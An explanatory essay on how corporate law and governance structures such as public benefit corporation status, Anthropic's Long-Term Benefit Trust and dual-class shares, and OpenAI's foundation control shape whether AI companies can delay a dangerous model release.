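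Under ordinary company law, directors also have one duty that bears on safety, which is to make a good-faith effort to monitor the legal risks most important to the business. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. Directors of an AI company who never asked about catastrophic risk might face a similar claim. But directors could probably meet this duty by reading a report on the danger, even if they then approved the release.

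### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs). The directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

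A PBC's board could therefore cancel the release and say openly that it did so to protect strangers. It would also have a better defence for refusing a generous bid from a buyer it considered dangerous.

But the law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Another PBC's board could look at the same evidence, decide that the profits and medical benefits outweighed the added risk of extinction, and approve the release. Under the statute, directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Both boards would probably win in court. Directors must therefore consider safety, but they can choose whether to put it first.

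The people at risk can't sue to enforce the balancing duty. Only shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the company can or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, those who own 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected for Anthropic, 2 percent would be $30 billion, so the listing made it far easier for a shareholder to qualify. But shareholders seldom have a financial reason to sue over risks their company took with other people's lives.

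*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in volume 138 of the *Harvard Law Review*, reports very little public litigation over directors' pursuit of a stated purpose. It also says some scholars consider the public benefit corporation (PBC) form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects most directors who want to be careful.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the PBC form lets directors balance these interests but doesn't make them accountable to anyone besides shareholders. The company created the Trust to fill that gap.

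### Anthropic's Trust, founders and employees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five people who have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original 2023 design. Special shares would let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three.

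The board later grew to seven seats, and in April 2026 the Trust's appointees became a majority, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion. One of them resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), and his seat was still empty in early October.

Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders a controlling vote on most other matters. The Anthropic prospectus sets out five classes of shares:

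| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | The Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
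| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic can't dilute the founders' single Class F share by issuing more stock, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

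The Trust's power depends on what the trustees know and care about. In late October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' experience may help them stand up to executives, but they will need independent technical advice to judge whether a model is dangerous.

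Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also overrule the Trust by changing its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argued that this might leave the Trust with little real authority. loops found no such mechanism in the charter and inferred that it must be in the Trust's agreement, which was not public in early October.

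Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust together. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Needing the employees' support does limit the founders' power. But both groups work for the company and own its shares, so the Trust is weakest when both favor the same profitable decision.

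### If the chief executive and the Trust's directors disagree

If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model that the Trust's directors thought was too dangerous, they would first have to learn about it in time. The prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), and under Anthropic's scaling policy, not every release goes to the board. The directors can still ask about releases. In October, both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, were directors whom the Trust had apparently chosen.

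If all seven seats are filled and the Trust's four directors agree, they can outvote the other three and forbid the release. They can also dismiss Amodei as chief executive, because a board has authority over management.

The Trust had a majority of the board's seats on paper, but in early October it had left one of them empty, which would have made the vote three against three. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties as long as he was a director without a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have approved his own release.

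The founders can't use their 50.1 percent to remove the Trust's directors. They could ask the trustees to replace those directors, but the trustees could refuse. The founders could then seek the employees' support to overrule the Trust, if Mowshowitz is right about that power. They could also threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them.

Suppose the Trust's directors side with Amodei, but the trustees think they are wrong. The trustees can remove those directors and elect others, though the model may be public before they finish. Ordinary shareholders cannot stop the release. One could sue, but would probably lose unless the directors had been careless or had a conflict of interest.

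*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that, according to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and certain groups of long-term shareholders can sue to enforce the Trust's terms. The chapter adds that these shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who let it make money in dangerous ways.

### OpenAI's board and the return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors once had more legal power than Anthropic's Trust. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders who could sue or replace its directors. When it needed more money, it created for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit's control. It capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment and advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The cap was generous, since Microsoft's $13 billion investment could have returned $1.3 trillion.

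In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft assured them of jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

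The employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors were arranging to buy some of their shares in a sale that eventually valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After the dismissal, outside investors began withdrawing from such deals and considered valuing the shares at zero. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's computers, and Altman had once said that losing access to them would effectively paralyse its work.

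The board had not tried to block a dangerous model, so the episode doesn't show what employees would have done if it had. Employees may also have trusted Altman more than directors who gave them little explanation. But the directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive and couldn't make the dismissal last, because employees and a supplier could have left them in charge of an empty company.

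### OpenAI's conversion and the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26 percent of its shares. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on profits.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the conversion after OpenAI accepted several conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to halt a release, even if the release is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

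These conditions go further than PBC law. In the worked example, an ordinary PBC's directors could count the $20 billion in favour of the release, but OpenAI's directors would have to leave it out when deciding whether the release was safe enough. Public officials can also go to court to enforce the duties of a charity's directors, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on shareholders.

The directors still have to decide what the mission requires. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that an early release would serve that mission. The main weakness is that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board (Fortune, 2026), so they would often be supervising themselves. OpenAI's directors have a stronger legal duty to put safety first, but Anthropic's trustees are more separate from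 the company they oversee.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware corporation. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that give them a narrow majority of the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence from Google, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. If Demis Hassabis thought a release was too dangerous and Alphabet's management disagreed, he could argue or resign, but he would have no separate board with the power to support him.

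Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could hold back a dangerous model for years without fear of losing his job. That control also means a director would need his agreement to stop him from releasing one.

xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada PBC, but had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controls, absorbed it in February 2026. A founder with enough votes can thus drop a public purpose as easily as he adopted one. Delaware also lets a PBC become an ordinary company by a majority vote of its shares, unless its charter demands more, though the board must approve the change first. At Anthropic, the Trust's directors could therefore block such a conversion if they held together.

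### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way takeovers and share-price pressure push a well-meaning company towards profit. After Altman's return, the law professor Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies. According to Board Agenda's summary, he argued that a company serious about its social purpose has to constrain both investors and executives, and that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive.

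*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders but left themselves exposed to people with more leverage, the employees and technology companies to whom they gave valuable shares. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". An unhappy shareholder can usually only sell, whereas a researcher can take rare skills to a rival and a cloud provider can withhold computing power.

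Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also supply much of its computing power, so an executive who needs more of it next year will listen to them. The founders' judgment could also drift toward commercial interests, because each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the expected valuation. Even after giving away 80 percent, as they have pledged, each would keep about $4 billion.

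Employees don't always push towards profit, though. In 2018, protests by Google's staff led the company to let a military AI contract lapse. Many of the employees who asked the US government in July 2026 to help build tools for slowing AI down had valuable shares. If a company hires people because they worry about AI, they may be harder to win over to a reckless release than its investors are.

There is also evidence that such structures can last. A foundation has controlled the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk for decades. The chapter cites research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, who found that foundation-owned companies are relatively successful. They found that these companies benefit from some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers, and do well when the directors think of themselves as virtual owners. OpenAI's boards overlap, so they lack this separation.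 Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which may make it hard for them to feel like owners.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, raise the opposite worry, that guardians of a mission can do harm. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced an end to sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states sold investments in Unilever, which then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territory. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They see this danger as one explanation for why Anthropic's Trust can be overruled.

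Independence doesn't guarantee good judgement. But a board can later release a model it was wrong to delay, while it may not be able to undo the damage from one it was wrong to release. If extinction is a serious possibility, it makes sense to make it easier for guardians to delay a release than to force one through. Letting the company's founders and staff override a delay gives up some of that protection.

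The chapter also considers ways to change the incentives. For example, a company could give staff more shares after three years if it met its safety goals, and fewer if there were accidents. But researchers working on a danger that is ten years away would receive their shares long before anyone knew whether they had been careful. Boards also often set such targets so low that executives nearly always meet them.

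Alternatively, the company could borrow money cheaply through bonds that turn into shares if it abandons its mission. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, so they would lose money by pushing it to do so. Few investors would buy such bonds from a start-up, but a listed company can offer them to the public, including ordinary savers who might accept a lower return for the sake of safety.

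### What a stock market listing changes

Once a company is publicly listed, investors can add to amoral drift by threatening managers' jobs. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had a private certification for socially responsible companies when it sold shares to the public in 2015. In 2017, under pressure from investors, it replaced its chief executive and cut jobs. The certifier required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), but Etsy let the certification lapse instead.

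Large institutional investors usually want quick profits and pressure managers to deliver them or be replaced, according to Strine. Anthropic's share classes remove most of that threat, because Class A shareholders can't outvote the founders or choose the Trust's directors. The company warned investors that they may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

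Investors can still respond to a safety delay by selling their shares. If the share price falls, the company has to issue more shares to raise the same amount, and its pay offers become less attractive to recruits. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. A listed company sees that cost sooner, because everyone there can watch the share price fall on the day the delay is announced.

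But the listing could also weaken the drift, because employees can eventually sell their shares. In the worked example, the early release is financially worthwhile for anyone with more than 7.5 percent of their savings in the firm. An employee with 90 percent of their savings in the firm would gain 1.2 percent of those savings, against an expected loss of 0.1 percent. If the same employee sold nearly all the shares and bought a broad fund, the expected loss would exceed the gain. A company that wanted its staff to be cautious could encourage them to sell.

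Listed companies also have to be more careful about what they say. Investors who lose money because a company misled them can sue, so a false claim about safety testing is riskier. A company can still drop a promise it made sincerely, and its lawyers may advise it to promise less.

Stock exchanges also have governance rules, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt from some of them because of the Trust's power over its board. Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. An independent committee would be more likely to nominate directors willing to oppose her brother Dario, the chief executive.

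New York City Comptroller Mark Levine urged Anthropic to pause its plans to go public until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The comptroller advises the pension funds of the city's workers, whose savings are spread across the economy and would suffer from a disaster at any one company. Anthropic went ahead and sold shares to the public in November. A pension fund that shares Levine's concerns can refuse to buy the stock, but if it buys, it gets no vote that could make the company slow down.
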